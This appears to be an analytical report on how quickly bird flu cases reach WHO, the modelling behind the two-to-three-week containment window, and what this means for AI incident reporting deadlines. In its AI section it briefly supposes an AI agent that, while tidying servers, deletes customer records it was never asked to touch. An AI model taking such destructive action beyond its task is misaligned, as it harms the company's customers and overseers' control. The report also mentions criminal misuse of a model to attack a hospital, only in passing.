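# How fast must AI incident reports reach regulators? Lessons from bird flu reporting and the two-to-three-week containment window

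## Why compare bird flu reports with AI incident reports?

Health ministries report outbreaks of new diseases to the World Health Organization (WHO), and more recent laws require AI developers to report certain failures and misuses of their products. Both kinds of report are meant to reach an authority early enough for it to act, so both need a deadline. A sensible deadline depends on the containment window, the period in which people can still stop the harm from spreading beyond control. In 2006, WHO officials put this window at two to three weeks for pandemic influenza, and one of them complained that about half of all bird flu reports were taking most of that time to arrive.

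### Omi's two figures

On 24 January 2006, Shigeru Omi, WHO's regional director for the Western Pacific, told WHO's Executive Board that containment measures would have to come within two or three weeks of the detection of a potentially pandemic event. He added that countries had met that target for only half of the reported human cases of H5N1 bird flu. The source is a brief remark in the French minutes of the session, WHO's *Troisième séance* (2006).

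Omi was blunter in May, at the end of an Asia-Pacific ministers' meeting in Danang, Vietnam. He said that every step of a containment effort had to fit into two to three weeks and that reporting was only the first step, yet "it takes sometimes more than two weeks for half of the cases", according to Fox News' *WHO*. Modern Ghana's *Nations Urged on Bird Flu Response Time* (2006) carried the same remarks on 6 May. VOA's *Rapid Containment Key to Preventing Bird Flu Pandemic* reported that Omi repeated the two-to-three-week figure in Jakarta that month.

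So the famous half is an official's remark, which reached the public mostly through the press. Neither the minutes nor the news reports name a dataset behind it. The nearest candidate is an analysis of 203 confirmed cases that WHO (2006) published on 30 June, covering December 2003 to April 2006. WHO's analysts measured the time from the onset of symptoms to hospital admission (median four days) and, in fatal cases, to death (median nine days). Neither interval is a reporting delay, but they suggest where the delay arose. If the typical patient was in hospital by the fourth day, most of a two-week lag must have built up afterwards, among doctors, laboratories and ministries. WHO's analysts also warned that countries had collected the records for surveillance, not research, and that their quality varied. The date of hospital admission was missing for 45 of the 203 patients. Any delay that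 Omi's staff calculated from such records would therefore have been rough.

The accounts also disagree about when the two to three weeks begin. In the Executive Board minutes, they run from detection of the event. In the Danang reports, they run from when the strain starts spreading among people, which could be much earlier, and in Jakarta from the first signs of that spread. WHO's containment protocol of October 2007 assumes that antiviral drugs will reach people within about three weeks of detection of the first cluster of cases, a figure that WHO (2007) took from mathematical models of an outbreak. Detection is the only starting point planners can use during an outbreak, because nobody knows when the spread began until investigators have reconstructed it.

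### Why one sick person matters

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people but does not spread easily among them. The first known human infections were in Hong Kong in 1997, where 18 people fell ill and six died. The cases stopped after the authorities killed all the territory's chickens. From mid-2003 the virus spread through poultry across South-East Asia, then into central Asia, Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By the end of April 2006, nine countries had reported 205 confirmed human cases to WHO, 113 of them fatal. The death rate among the cases WHO analysed was 56%, though that counts only people who had symptoms and a positive laboratory test.

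Most of these patients had caught the virus from birds, and an infection that stops with one patient does not start a pandemic. But according to the WHO minutes, Margaret Chan, then an assistant director-general, said at the same January session that each sporadic human case gives the virus another chance to mutate. A mutation that let it pass easily between people could start a pandemic.

Another, more practical reason is that health officials recognise a dangerous cluster by putting single cases together. A WHO draft plan from March 2006 advised investigating any group of three or more people who had unexplained, moderate to severe respiratory illness, whose symptoms had begun within seven to ten days of one another, and who had probably been exposed to H5N1 (CIDRAP News, *WHO issues revised plan to douse pandemic spark*, 2006). If each case takes more than two weeks to reach the officials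 who compare them, any cluster they find will already be more than two weeks old.

This exposes a weakness in Omi's comparison. His containment window applies to a strain that spreads between people, but his reporting delays come from a virus that mostly did not. A ministry might report a fast-growing cluster much sooner than one sick farmer, or later if it feared for trade and tourism. Omi in effect assumed that the delay in an emergency would be similar to the everyday delay, which is reasonable when no such emergency has yet happened.

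### Fourteen days out of twenty-one

Several steps come between the first symptoms and any attempt at containment. Detection occurs when someone able to report first recognises that something is wrong. Confirmation is the test or investigation that then establishes what happened. Notification is the formal report to the authority meant to receive it, and that authority can join the response only once notified.

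Suppose a district doctor notices on day 0 that several neighbours have the same severe pneumonia. The doctor sends samples to a laboratory, which in 2006 might well have been in another country, because WHO's reference laboratories did the confirmatory testing for states without reliable capacity of their own. The result comes back, the ministry discusses it, and on day 14 the ministry notifies WHO. If the window is 21 days from detection, the sum is short:

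days left for action = window − (detection to confirmation + confirmation to notification) = 21 − 14 = 7

In those seven days, WHO and the government would have to assess the outbreak together, decide whether to attempt containment, and bring in the drugs. CIDRAP News reported that under the March draft, the manufacturer Roche held 1.5 million doses in the United States and as many in Switzerland, and mass dispensing had to start by day 21. If the window is two weeks, Omi's lower figure, a report that takes 14 days leaves no time. If the window is 21 days, a report that takes three days leaves 18 days instead of seven.

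Subtracting the delay from the window is valid only if both start from the same event. If the ministry's 14 days ran from the first patient's onset, and the doctor detected the cluster on day 5, only nine of those days count against a three-week window that opens at detection, which leaves 12. Omi's half, as the Danang reports give it, runs from detection, so it can be compared with WHO's three weeks. But it understates the full delay because it excludes any time that passed before detection.

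Countries can also save time by notifying WHO before a laboratory has confirmed the virus. The Government of Japan's *Japan-WHO Joint Meeting on Early Response to Potential Influenza Pandemic* (2006) reports that a meeting in Tokyo on 12 and 13 January 2006 recommended that countries notify WHO of early signals immediately and assess them jointly afterwards. CIDRAP News' *WHO issues rapid-response plan for flu pandemic* (2006) reports that WHO's first draft plan, later that month, gave countries 24 hours to report such signals. Containment still required laboratory confirmation of a new virus. But if a ministry notifies WHO on day 1 while the laboratory works until day 6, the two delays overlap and take six days in total instead of seven. WHO can also use those days to get people and drugs ready.

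A report on day 22 would still have value. The seven days in the example are the time left for a full attempt to stop the virus, and the value of acting declines after that. The March draft ruled out an attempt only once more than four to six weeks had passed since the initial cluster was identified. Slowing a pandemic is also useful in itself, since each day gained would allow the production of around five million doses of vaccine, according to WHO's January draft.

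### The duty to notify WHO

States report outbreaks to WHO under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which are binding under international law. When Omi spoke, the current version, agreed in 2005, was not due to take effect until June 2007, and the Executive Board was debating whether countries should voluntarily apply parts of it early. In the half of H5N1 reports that were late, countries therefore did not break any deadline in the new rules.

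Those rules require national authorities to be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The duty to notify is in Article 6, whose current wording appears in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). It covers every event that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern", roughly an event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Officials consider four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must notify WHO if the answer to any two is yes. For a few diseases, including human influenza of a new subtype, they must notify WHO without going through the questions.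 WHO wanted notice of such a virus whether or not it had passed between people.

The rules therefore allow up to three days between a report's arrival at the national level and its arrival at WHO. But a legal deadline runs only from its trigger, the event or state of knowledge that starts it. The trigger for the 24-hour limit is the completed assessment. Neither the onset of the patient's illness nor the district doctor's first suspicion starts a deadline. If the news takes eleven days to travel from the village to the capital, a government can meet both limits and still send WHO a case that is two weeks old.

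WHO can learn of an outbreak from unofficial sources without waiting for the government to report it, and the country must then verify the information, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. This second channel limits the damage when a ministry is slow or reluctant to report.

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, amended the Regulations in June 2024 and left the 24 hours alone. The changes lie around it:

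- Where a government has too little information to tell whether an event is notifiable, it "should" now keep WHO advised and consult it. The older text said "may".
- Where a government declines WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough to justify it, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states. Here too the older word was "may".
- Each state must name a National IHR Authority to coordinate the work at home.
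- WHO's director-general can declare a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alarm for a communicable disease that is spreading widely and overwhelming health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.

Member states rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events short of an international emergency. The amendments therefore press governments to report while they are still unsure, but set no deadline in hours.

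The Regulations bind 196 states. According to WHO, 182 of them are under the amended text, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The rest remain under earlier versions with the same 24-hour rule. The number under the amended text may since have risen, because WHO (2024) had set a later starting date, 19 September 2026, for some states. The United States' duty to notify is now in doubt, because it has left WHO and 194 of the 196 parties came under the Regulations as WHO members.

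### AI incidents and the same sum

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or someone's use of one, causes serious harm or comes close to it. Some incidents are misuse, such as a criminal getting a model to find the weak points in a hospital's network and write the program that locks its files. In others the model itself fails, as when an AI agent told to tidy up a company's servers deletes customer records that nobody had asked it to touch. US state laws set deadlines for developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the EU AI Act sets deadlines for a similar category, "serious incidents".

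The chain of steps fits these cases fairly well. In the hospital case, onset is when the attack begins. Detection might come when an employee of the AI developer notices a strange pattern in one customer's account, and confirmation when investigators establish what the customer was doing. Notification is the developer's report to a regulator. A delay at any step also delays whatever depends on it.

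Reporting delays may not reduce the time available for containment in AI incidents as they do in bird flu outbreaks. The district doctor who spots a cluster of pneumonia has no stockpile of antivirals and no power to close roads. Containment has to wait for others, so each day of reporting delay leaves one day less to contain the outbreak. An AI developer that spots the criminal can close the account within the hour and tell the regulator the next week. If closing the account ends the danger, the late report does not hinder containment. But if the criminal has already moved to another company's model, or the program is already running in other hospitals, the people who could still intervene do not know that they need to, and the week's delay may do great harm.

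Nothing so far in this report shows that AI incidents have a containment window, let alone one of 21 days. The harm might be complete within minutes, as with the deleted records, or it might continue for months and still be easy to stop. Omi's arithmetic applies to AI incidents only if there is a point after which action comes too late, and if the authority that receives the report, or someone it can warn, has a part in that action.

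## Where do the two to three weeks come from, and do they hold up?

WHO's two to three weeks go back to two computer simulations of a flu outbreak in Southeast Asia, both published on 3 August 2005. Researchers used them to test whether drugs, quarantine and school closures could stop a pandemic strain near where it first spread. They also studied how late such an effort could begin, but they answered that question less precisely than WHO's later plans suggest.

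### How fast an outbreak grows

Two quantities largely determine how quickly an epidemic grows at first. R0 is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. The generation time is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If R0 is below 1, the chain of infection dies out. H5N1 is far below 1 today. PoultryMed's *Epidemiological parameters of human H5N1* (2025) gives an R0 of 0.04 to 0.05 for the recent outbreak in the United States. So the containment window concerns a virus that does not yet exist, a new flu strain with an R0 above 1 that may or may not descend from H5N1.

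Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues (2005), in *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia*, put the generation time of human flu at 2.6 days, where most earlier models had assumed about four. They worked it out from records of illness in households and of an outbreak aboard an aeroplane. With that figure, anyone can estimate the cost of a delay:

new infections after t days = new infections at the start × R0^(t ÷ 2.6)

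At 2.6 days per generation, three weeks is about 8.1 generations. Infections multiply about 26-fold in that time at an R0 of 1.5, and about 115-fold at an R0 of 1.8.

| Days without control | Growth at R0 1.1 | Growth at R0 1.5 | Growth at R0 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 5-fold |
| 14 | 1.7-fold | 9-fold | 24-fold |
| 21 | 2.2-fold | 26-fold | 115-fold |

This approximation treats every generation as exactly 2.6 days long and every case as infecting exactly R0 others, with no shortage of people to infect. In reality the intervals vary, and people infected sooner can infect others sooner, so growth at a given R0 is somewhat faster than the formula gives. Chance also matters while there are only a few cases. Ferguson and colleagues noted that at low R0 most outbreaks that begin with one person die out by chance.

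The generation time is uncertain. Ferguson's group gave a range of 2.1 to 3.0 days, which means the 26-fold growth could be anywhere from 17-fold to 58-fold. With the older figure of four days, it would be about 8-fold. An outbreak can therefore grow much more in three weeks with one flu virus than with another, and nobody will know which kind has emerged when the first reports come in.

### Longini's simulation

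The two-to-three-week window appears in the conclusion of a group led by Ira Longini of Emory University. According to CIDRAP News' *Two studies model containment strategies for pandemic flu* (2005), the group thought WHO's stockpile, then 120,000 courses of antiviral drugs, could be enough to contain a pandemic if the drugs reached the source within two to three weeks of detection.

Longini's group simulated 500,000 people in a region with the population density of rural Southeast Asia. They used Thai census data and a study of social ties in one rural district to help determine who met whom in households, schools, workplaces, markets and temples. Each run began with one infected person, and the computer drew at random who infected whom, so identical settings could produce no outbreak, a small one or a large one. The group counted an outbreak as contained if it ended with 500 cases or fewer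 (one person in a thousand).

They tried several measures. One was to give the antiviral drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) to the close contacts of each sick person. Another was to give it to nearly everyone in any locality with a case. They also simulated household quarantine, and vaccination before the outbreak with a vaccine that matched the virus poorly. These are the shares of outbreaks contained when the response began 14 days after the first person fell ill:

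| Measure | R0 1.4 | R0 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for 80% of close contacts | 98% | 33% |
| Drugs for 90% of people in affected localities | 95% | 59% |
| 70% household quarantine | 98% | 57% |
| Drugs for contacts plus quarantine | 100% | 100% |
| Drugs for contacts plus earlier vaccination of 50% | 100% | 98% |

Antiviral drugs alone stopped working reliably at an R0 of about 1.6. That is lower than the earlier estimates the group cited for past pandemics, which were 1.89 for 1968 in Hong Kong and 2 to 3 for 1918 in the United States. The group hoped that a virus new to humans would spread less easily at first, perhaps with an R0 barely above 1, and that responders would detect it before it adapted.

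The timing of the response mattered much less than R0. Longini's group started the measures 7, 14 or 21 days after the first symptomatic case and found little difference. With longer delays, the antiviral strategies began to weaken at 28 days, when there were 85 cases on average. Quarantine weakened at 42 days, with an average of 313 cases. Combinations that included vaccination before the outbreak still worked fairly well after 56 days and almost 900 cases.

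The measures still worked after a 21-day delay, the longest in the main set of runs. Drugs stopped working when the delay reached around four weeks, and other measures at still longer delays.

A threefold difference in delay can matter little even when cases are multiplying, as long as the measures are strong enough and the response can still cope with the number of cases. Suppose the measures cut the average number of onward infections per person from 1.4 to 0.8. Each person infectious at that moment then leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, counting that person. Ten infectious people lead to about 50 cases and fifty lead to about 250, so both outbreaks end below the ceiling of 500. A hundred infectious people would reach it. If the measures only cut the number to 1.1, an early start helps only by making the outbreak more likely to die out by luck.

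That second condition is easier to meet in the simulation than in reality, because the simulated responders work as well with 80 cases as with five. In a real district, the same few teams would have to find every patient, and their workload would grow each week as cases increased.

The simulation also contains a much shorter limit, which is easy to overlook beside WHO's three weeks. Once the simulated response has begun, patients and their contacts receive drugs the day after the patient falls ill. The group found that a two-day delay still left a substantial benefit, but a delay of three to five days left less. A health ministry that meets the three-week limit but then takes five days to reach each new patient's family would miss this shorter limit and lose some of the benefit.

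### Ferguson's simulation

Ferguson and colleagues simulated a far larger population of 85 million people, covering Thailand and a 100-kilometre strip of its neighbours. They placed the first infection in the most thinly populated third of the area. At an R0 of 1.5 with no control measures, cases stayed mostly near the starting point for the first 30 days. Between days 60 and 90, the epidemic went from mainly local to countrywide. It peaked around day 150 and had infected a third of the population by day 200. At an R0 of 1.8, it peaked around day 100.

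Here the days are counted from the first infection. The group advised that containment had to take effect before the outbreak spread countrywide, because at that stage there would be too many places to treat and infected travellers would probably have left the country.

In the group's simulations, the response begins once health workers have detected 20 cases, rather than on a set day. The group reasoned that officials might need at least ten cases to be sure that the virus had become more transmissible, and that about ten more would appear during detection and decision-making. After that, drugs had to quickly reach the people around each new patient, preferably more than 90% of them and within 48 hours.

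Giving drugs only to a patient's household, classmates and colleagues worked reliably up to an R0 of 1.25. Treating everyone within five kilometres raised the limit to 1.5 and used two million courses on average. Adding school closures and travel restrictions raised it to between 1.7 and 1.9, and the group concluded that containment was unlikely above 1.8. They also estimated the R0 of the 1918 virus at 1.8, so their methods would have been at their limit against the worst flu pandemic on record.

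A three-week wait fits this simulation badly. Ferguson's group assumed that health workers detect 45% of infections, so 20 detected cases mean about 44 infections. By the growth formula, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches that total in roughly 18 days at an R0 of 1.5. If the response began 21 days after that, on day 39, there would already be about 1,200 infections. Ferguson's successful responses ended with fewer than 150 cases on average, so an outbreak of 1,200 would be well outside anything the group reported as a success, though it might still be far from countrywide. WHO's three weeks therefore rest mainly on Longini's results. Ferguson's results support the general idea that there is time to act, but suggest that much of it will have gone by the time anyone is sure of the outbreak.

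People raised objections at once. Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News that birds would keep reintroducing the virus at the source, so containing it once would not end the danger. He also doubted that anyone could stop travellers who looked healthy from carrying it abroad. A later critique, *The model crisis, or how to have critical promiscuity*, accuses Ferguson's group of ignoring local social structures, customs and the way people keep livestock.

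This last charge is partly unfair, since the group used Thai data on households, schools, workplaces and travel, but it is stronger on behaviour. No one can tell from a census whether nine in ten villagers will take a drug for ten days because officials ask them to, and the group acknowledged that lower coverage would make the policy much less effective. They also called Thailand one of the best-prepared countries in the region. If the virus appeared near a border and only Thailand responded, the chance of success could fall substantially.

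### What WHO did with the results

WHO had turned the figure into a strict limit in the plan it issued at the end of May 2006. The Irish Times' *WHO issues plan in case of birdflu outbreak* quotes WHO as writing that, according to the models, containment had a chance "only" if people received the drugs within 21 days. Longini's group had found that starting within 21 days usually worked if R0 was low enough, and that much longer delays were risky. WHO's version therefore reports the research too strictly on the number of days and says too little about R0. It is still defensible as a planning rule, because a ministry will not know R0 at the start and a faster-spreading virus would leave less time.

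The same plan kept the January draft's 24-hour limit for notifying WHO and gave a laboratory another 24 hours to confirm that the virus had changed. Together these steps take two of the 21 days, whereas Omi was complaining of reports that took 14 days. In Vivo's *Avian flu* describes an updated draft that called for the first laboratory tests within 48 hours of detecting a cluster, and for countries to begin containment without waiting for a reference laboratory to check the result.

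By October 2007, WHO was more careful. Its protocol lists the three weeks among several "demanding assumptions" behind the models. The others are that at least 80% of the people in the affected area receive antiviral drugs in that time, that the outbreak is confined to one area, that health workers find and report cases quickly, and that people limit their movements. The 80% is a rough compromise between Longini's group, which had found that coverage of 70% or more could work at an R0 of up to 1.4, and Ferguson's, which preferred more than 90%.

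In practice, WHO and the government would draw a containment zone around the known cases and give 20 days of oseltamivir to everyone in it who was not already ill. Schools would close, and officials would discourage non-essential travel across the boundary. Health workers would look for cases that had spread beyond the zone into a surrounding buffer zone. The operation would last at least four to five weeks. WHO by then held three million treatment courses, but 20 days of prevention uses two courses per person, so the stockpile would have covered about 1.5 million people.

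To justify an operation, officials needed laboratory evidence of a new virus and signs that it was spreading efficiently between people, such as five or more closely linked cases or two or more generations of infection. The severity of the illness was not supposed to count, since a pandemic might begin mildly. WHO gave four reasons for holding off:

- Laboratories could not confirm a new influenza A virus.
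- Security or other practical problems made a fast enough response impossible.
- The national government decided against it.
- The virus had already spread too far.

None of these is a number of days, whereas the March 2006 draft set a cut-off of four to six weeks. In the 2007 protocol, the time since the first patients fell ill is only one of many factors. WHO kept three weeks as a target for getting drugs to people, but judged whether containment was still worth attempting by where the virus had spread.

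### Three weeks from which event?

Like the reports of Omi's remarks, the accounts of the 21-day limit disagree about when it starts. They choose at least five different events.

Longini's delays ran from the first symptoms, on average four days after infection, although CIDRAP News described them in August 2005 as running from infection. In March 2006, CIDRAP News reported that WHO's draft counted from detection of the first case of efficient spread between people. OODA Loop (2006) summarised the May 2006 plan as requiring drugs within three weeks of a confirmed outbreak, a still later starting point.

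| Account | Event that starts the three weeks |
|---|---|
| CIDRAP News, August 2005 | First infection |
| Longini's main simulations | First person with symptoms |
| CIDRAP News, March 2006 | Detection of the first case of efficient human spread |
| WHO, main text of the 2007 protocol | Detection of the initial cluster |
| OODA Loop, May 2006 | Confirmation of an outbreak |
| WHO, summary of the 2007 protocol | None given |

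Two officials who each promise to act "within three weeks" could be planning for very different outbreaks if they start counting from different events. Suppose the first infection occurs on day 0, the first symptoms appear on day 4, a doctor detects the cluster on day 14, and a laboratory confirms the virus on day 16. A 21-day window closes on day 21 if it runs from infection, day 25 from symptoms, day 35 from detection, and day 37 from confirmation. Between day 21 and day 37, infections multiply about 12-fold at an R0 of 1.5 and about 37-fold at an R0 of 1.8.

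The most consequential change is counting the three weeks from detection instead of from first symptoms. Longini's group said that their delay could include the time it takes to recognise the illness. If recognition takes ten days, only 11 of their 21 days remain after detection. WHO's planners counted all 21 from detection. Longini's group encouraged this by also writing "detection" in their conclusion, as if doctors would spot the first case as soon as it appeared. Their later runs suggest that about a week of extra delay might be tolerable at a low R0, but they don't support allowing three weeks after detection regardless of how long the virus has already spread unnoticed.

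### The pandemic of 2009

The next flu pandemic began less than two years after WHO published the protocol, and nobody attempted to contain it at the source. On 15 April 2009 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified a new H1N1 virus, related to pig viruses, in a sample from a child in California. Two days later it found the virus in a second child, who lived about 200 kilometres away and had no known contact with the first child's family. The United States notified WHO on 18 April. On 23 April laboratories linked the virus to outbreaks of respiratory illness in Mexico, and on 27 April WHO declared that containment was not feasible.

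The virus was reported three days after it was first identified, which is very good. Within 12 days of identification, there was no longer any hope of containing it. Officials could have met every WHO notification deadline and still been too late, because the virus had been spreading among people for months before anyone recognised it.

Most estimates put the virus's R0 near 1.5, within the range that both groups had judged containable. But the planners had wrongly assumed that someone would notice the first cluster. They had been watching for a severe disease among people who kept poultry in Asia, and a mostly mild one emerged in North America in the middle of the ordinary flu season. Osterholm had warned of this in March 2006, when he told CIDRAP News that a pandemic strain emerging in any of several places with recent bird flu clusters would by then have been "long gone" to the rest of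 the world.

The 2009 pandemic is evidence about how long a virus spreads before it is detected, a period that WHO's clock leaves out. It did not test whether the drugs and quarantines work, or whether 21 days is the right figure. A more severe virus would probably be detected sooner. Ferguson's group made the same point in 2005, when they suggested that a deadlier strain might be easier to contain because more of its victims would be noticed.

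### What newer models add

Three more recent studies focus on the first few infections after a bird flu virus passes to a person. They examine what local health workers could do in the days before a national operation would begin, and contain little about mass antiviral campaigns.

Cherian and Menon (2025) simulated a village of 9,667 people in Namakkal, a poultry district in southern India. The virus spreads through the birds at one workplace, may infect some of its 165 workers, and can then pass to their 476 household contacts and on to the rest of the village. The simulated authorities quarantine all the workers' households once the number of infectious people reaches a threshold. With a threshold of two, R0 stayed below 1 and the epidemic did not take off. With a threshold of ten, R0 was about the same as with no quarantine.

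Part of the contrast comes from how Cherian and Menon measured R0. They counted infections over the 21 days after the virus first passed to a person, and ten simultaneous cases usually took much longer than that to appear. In many runs, the quarantine had barely started, or hadn't started, when the counting stopped. The result therefore does not establish that a quarantine at ten cases fails once it is in place. Their argument for acting earlier depends more on how far the virus has spread through the network. While it is still among the workers and their families, the authorities know whom to quarantine. Once it has reached the families' colleagues and classmates, quarantining the workers' households no longer contains it, and Cherian and Menon think only much harsher measures would.

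They also found that killing the chickens before infection among them peaked, at about two weeks, made it likely that no worker would fall ill. That deadline is counted from when the chickens get sick, not from a human case.

In *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* (2025), Avkan, Gokool and colleagues at the University of Bristol asked people in Britain who work with birds, most of them poultry farmers, how many others they met in a day. The average among the 197 usable answers was 4.6. The team then ran 9,000 simulated outbreaks for each setting. At an R0 of 1.1, just above the level at which an outbreak can keep growing, the average outbreak had 41 cases without control and seven with contact tracing and self-isolation. The simulated tracing was fairly modest. Health workers reached 40% of the contacts of people with symptoms,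 and 40% of infected people had no symptoms. The benefit shrank as the share without symptoms rose.

Avkan and colleagues did not go above an R0 of 1.1, so their results do not carry over to the viruses with an R0 of 1.5 or 1.8 that the 2005 groups had in mind. They also did not vary the starting date, and they assumed that traced contacts who fall ill isolate on the same day, which they admitted may be optimistic. The study does support the value of catching a virus early in its adaptation to people. By the growth formula, cases take about 19 days to double at an R0 of 1.1, but only about three days at 1.8. At the slower rate, ordinary local measures can do much of the containment.

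The third study starts from a real patient in British Columbia whose source of infection investigators never found. York University's *Researchers model how to contain Avian flu H5N1* describes simulations of Abbotsford, a Canadian town surrounded by poultry farms. Self-isolation by people with symptoms had a significant effect. Vaccinating after a case appeared added little to that effect, but vaccinating farmers beforehand, with or without their households, added a great deal. Seyed Moghadas, one of the researchers, said a vaccine could take several weeks to have an effect across a population.

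This agrees with Longini's group, which found two decades earlier that vaccination before the outbreak kept containment possible after eight weeks. The length of the window depends on preparation. A region with vaccinated farm workers has longer to respond to the same virus than one without. A single figure for every country, such as WHO's, doesn't reflect these differences.

### Days or cases?

If the number of infections decides whether a response can succeed, a limit in cases seems more sensible than a limit in days. The two are easy to convert. Rearranging the growth formula gives:

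days available = generation time × ln(largest manageable number ÷ number at detection) ÷ ln(R0)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Take 85 cases as the most that an antiviral campaign can face, since Longini's began to weaken at about that point, and 2.6 days as the generation time. The days available after detection are then:

| Cases at detection | R0 1.1 | R0 1.5 | R0 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 28 | 20 |
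| 5 | 77 | 18 | 13 |
| 20 | 39 | 9 | 6 |

The table gives two to three weeks for a virus of moderate speed detected at about five cases, which is a reasonable middle figure. But the same campaign has less than a week if the virus is fast and the cluster already has 20 people, and more than two months if the virus is barely spreading. The last column is also too optimistic. In Longini's simulations, drugs alone were unreliable at an R0 of 1.8 regardless of timing, so a careful planner would lower the ceiling as R0 rises.

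The main advantage of a limit set in cases rather than time is that it adjusts to how fast the virus spreads. An outbreak will reach twenty detected cases sooner if R0 is 1.8 than if it is 1.1, and an official who acts on the count does not need to know R0. A case limit also corresponds better to the resources that run out during a response, such as drugs, hospital beds and contact tracers.

No single limit on cases or days applies to every containment plan. Cherian and Menon's household quarantine worked at two cases, Ferguson's rings of antiviral treatment began at 20, and Longini's quarantine worked until about 300. The numbers differ because the measures differ, as do the assumptions about who can carry them out. Twenty cases in one village are also easier to contain than six cases in six cities, which is presumably why WHO's 2007 protocol called for assessing the extent of the spread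 and set no maximum for cases or days.

The more serious problem is that officials see only the cases that someone has found. On 17 April 2009 there were two confirmed infections with the new virus, few enough under any of these limits for containment to seem possible. But the two patients were children who lived far apart and had never met, so investigators knew there had to be other infections linking them. A case limit is only as reliable as the surveillance behind it. Where doctors miss most patients, the count stays low and the outbreak looks easier to contain than it is.

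Dates are a poor guide to the size of an outbreak, but a ministry knows the day it received a laboratory result, and anyone can check later whether it passed the result on within 24 hours. Time is therefore a good basis for reporting duties, while the number and spread of cases are a better basis for deciding whether containment is still worth trying. WHO's plans used both in roughly this way. Countries had a day to notify WHO of a suspicious cluster, and the decision to attempt containment then depended on a joint assessment of how far the virus had spread.

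## How long do human bird flu cases take to reach WHO?

Governments notified WHO of human H5N1 cases in early 2026 between a few days and almost four weeks after the patients fell ill. Only three cases have full dates. In those, most of the time passed before a laboratory found the virus, and notification then took three days at most. Omi complained in 2006 that half of all cases took more than two weeks. Reports of human infections with some other animal flu viruses still take weeks or months to reach WHO after a laboratory has identified the virus.

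### WHO and ProMED, 2003 to 2009

Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, compared when WHO's Disease Outbreak News and ProMED-mail published news of the same outbreaks. ProMED-mail is a non-governmental service that collects reports from individuals and the media and can post them without official clearance. The team matched WHO's items on avian flu and H1N1 from 2003 to June 2009 with ProMED's reports of the same outbreaks. They found 423 pairs and discarded those in which ProMED had taken its report from WHO, which left 322.

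ProMED was ahead of WHO by 4.09 days on average. The average was 4.96 days for the 272 avian flu reports and 2.26 days for the 50 on H1N1. Those two averages imply about 4.5 days overall, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly wrong. The gap ranged from WHO being 37 days ahead to ProMED being 54 days ahead.

Neither date is when a government notified WHO, which happens before WHO publishes. The United States notified WHO of three human cases between 16 October and 4 November 2026, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). WHO announced them on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *世卫：美国报告3例感染禽流感病例 1人死亡* (2026). That was 20 to 39 days after the notifications, so anyone who judged the US government by WHO's announcement would have overestimated its delay by weeks.

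The comparison also leaves out the time before either service knew of an outbreak. SARS had been spreading for three months when ProMED carried the first international news of it on 10 February 2003, but the team's measure counts only the one day between that report and WHO's.

This matters for the study's best-known result, that the odds of a gap longer than three days were about ten times higher in countries with strong civil liberties than in countries with weak ones. A simpler explanation than late reporting by free countries is that censorship can delay both ProMED's report and WHO's, which shortens the gap between them. Suppose an outbreak begins on day 0 in a country with a free press. A local newspaper covers it on day 3, ProMED reports it on day 4, and WHO publishes on day 10, so the gap is six days. In a country that censors its newspapers, both services may hear nothing until the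 government announces the outbreak on day 30. ProMED publishes that day and WHO on day 31, so the gap is one day, although the world learned of the outbreak almost four weeks later than in the first country.

Tsai and colleagues had predicted longer gaps in free countries for this reason. Their result is evidence that a free press helps ProMED, but we can't infer from it which governments notify WHO promptly. The effect size is also very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the tenfold figure runs from 1.7 to 65.

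The team credited the 2005 International Health Regulations with narrowing the gap over time. That is doubtful, because they found a sharp fall in 2003 and 2004, before states had adopted the new rules. In their regression, the odds of a long gap also rise by 40% a year, which would mean the gap was widening, unless they coded the years in reverse.

### H5N1 cases in 2026

WHO's periodic risk assessments now include enough dates to work out some delays directly. WHO's *Influenza at the human-animal interface* (2026) covers late January to March. The blog Avian Flu Diary's *WHO Influenza at the human-animal interface (May 8th)* (2026) reproduces much of the next assessment, which runs to 8 May. Three H5N1 cases have a date for every step. The figures are in days:

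| Patient | Onset to sample | Sample to positive test | Positive test to notification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in Chattogram, Bangladesh (onset 21 January) | 8 | 9 | 2 | 19 |
| Child in Sylhet, Bangladesh (onset 27 March) | 2 | 22 | 3 | 27 |
| Woman in Svay Rieng, Cambodia (onset 15 April) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

Together the three cases took 53 days, and 47 of those days came before the positive test.

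The Sylhet child went into hospital on 28 March, and doctors diagnosed measles with bronchopneumonia. Staff took a sample the next day as part of routine flu surveillance, and the child went home on 30 March. The sample took 22 days to reach Bangladesh's national institute, which tested it on the day it arrived, 20 April. The Chattogram child died on 1 February, six days before the institute received and tested that child's sample.

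All three notifications appear to meet the Regulations' three-day limit, but WHO learned of the Sylhet case 27 days after the child fell ill. By the growth formula, a virus with an R0 of 1.5 would multiply about 67-fold in that time, compared with threefold in the seven days of the Cambodian case. A growing cluster of severe pneumonia would probably have prompted someone to process the sample faster, but scattered mild cases might not have.

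Only some dates are available for three more patients. Cambodia notified WHO on 15 February of a man who had fallen ill on 5 February. It reported a three-year-old boy within three days of his first symptoms on 28 March, because a team investigating sick and dead poultry had taken a sample from him before he fell ill. India notified WHO on 27 March of a child who had entered hospital on 19 March. Of these six cases, only the two in Bangladesh took more than two weeks to reach WHO, counting from onset or, for the Indian child, from hospital admission.

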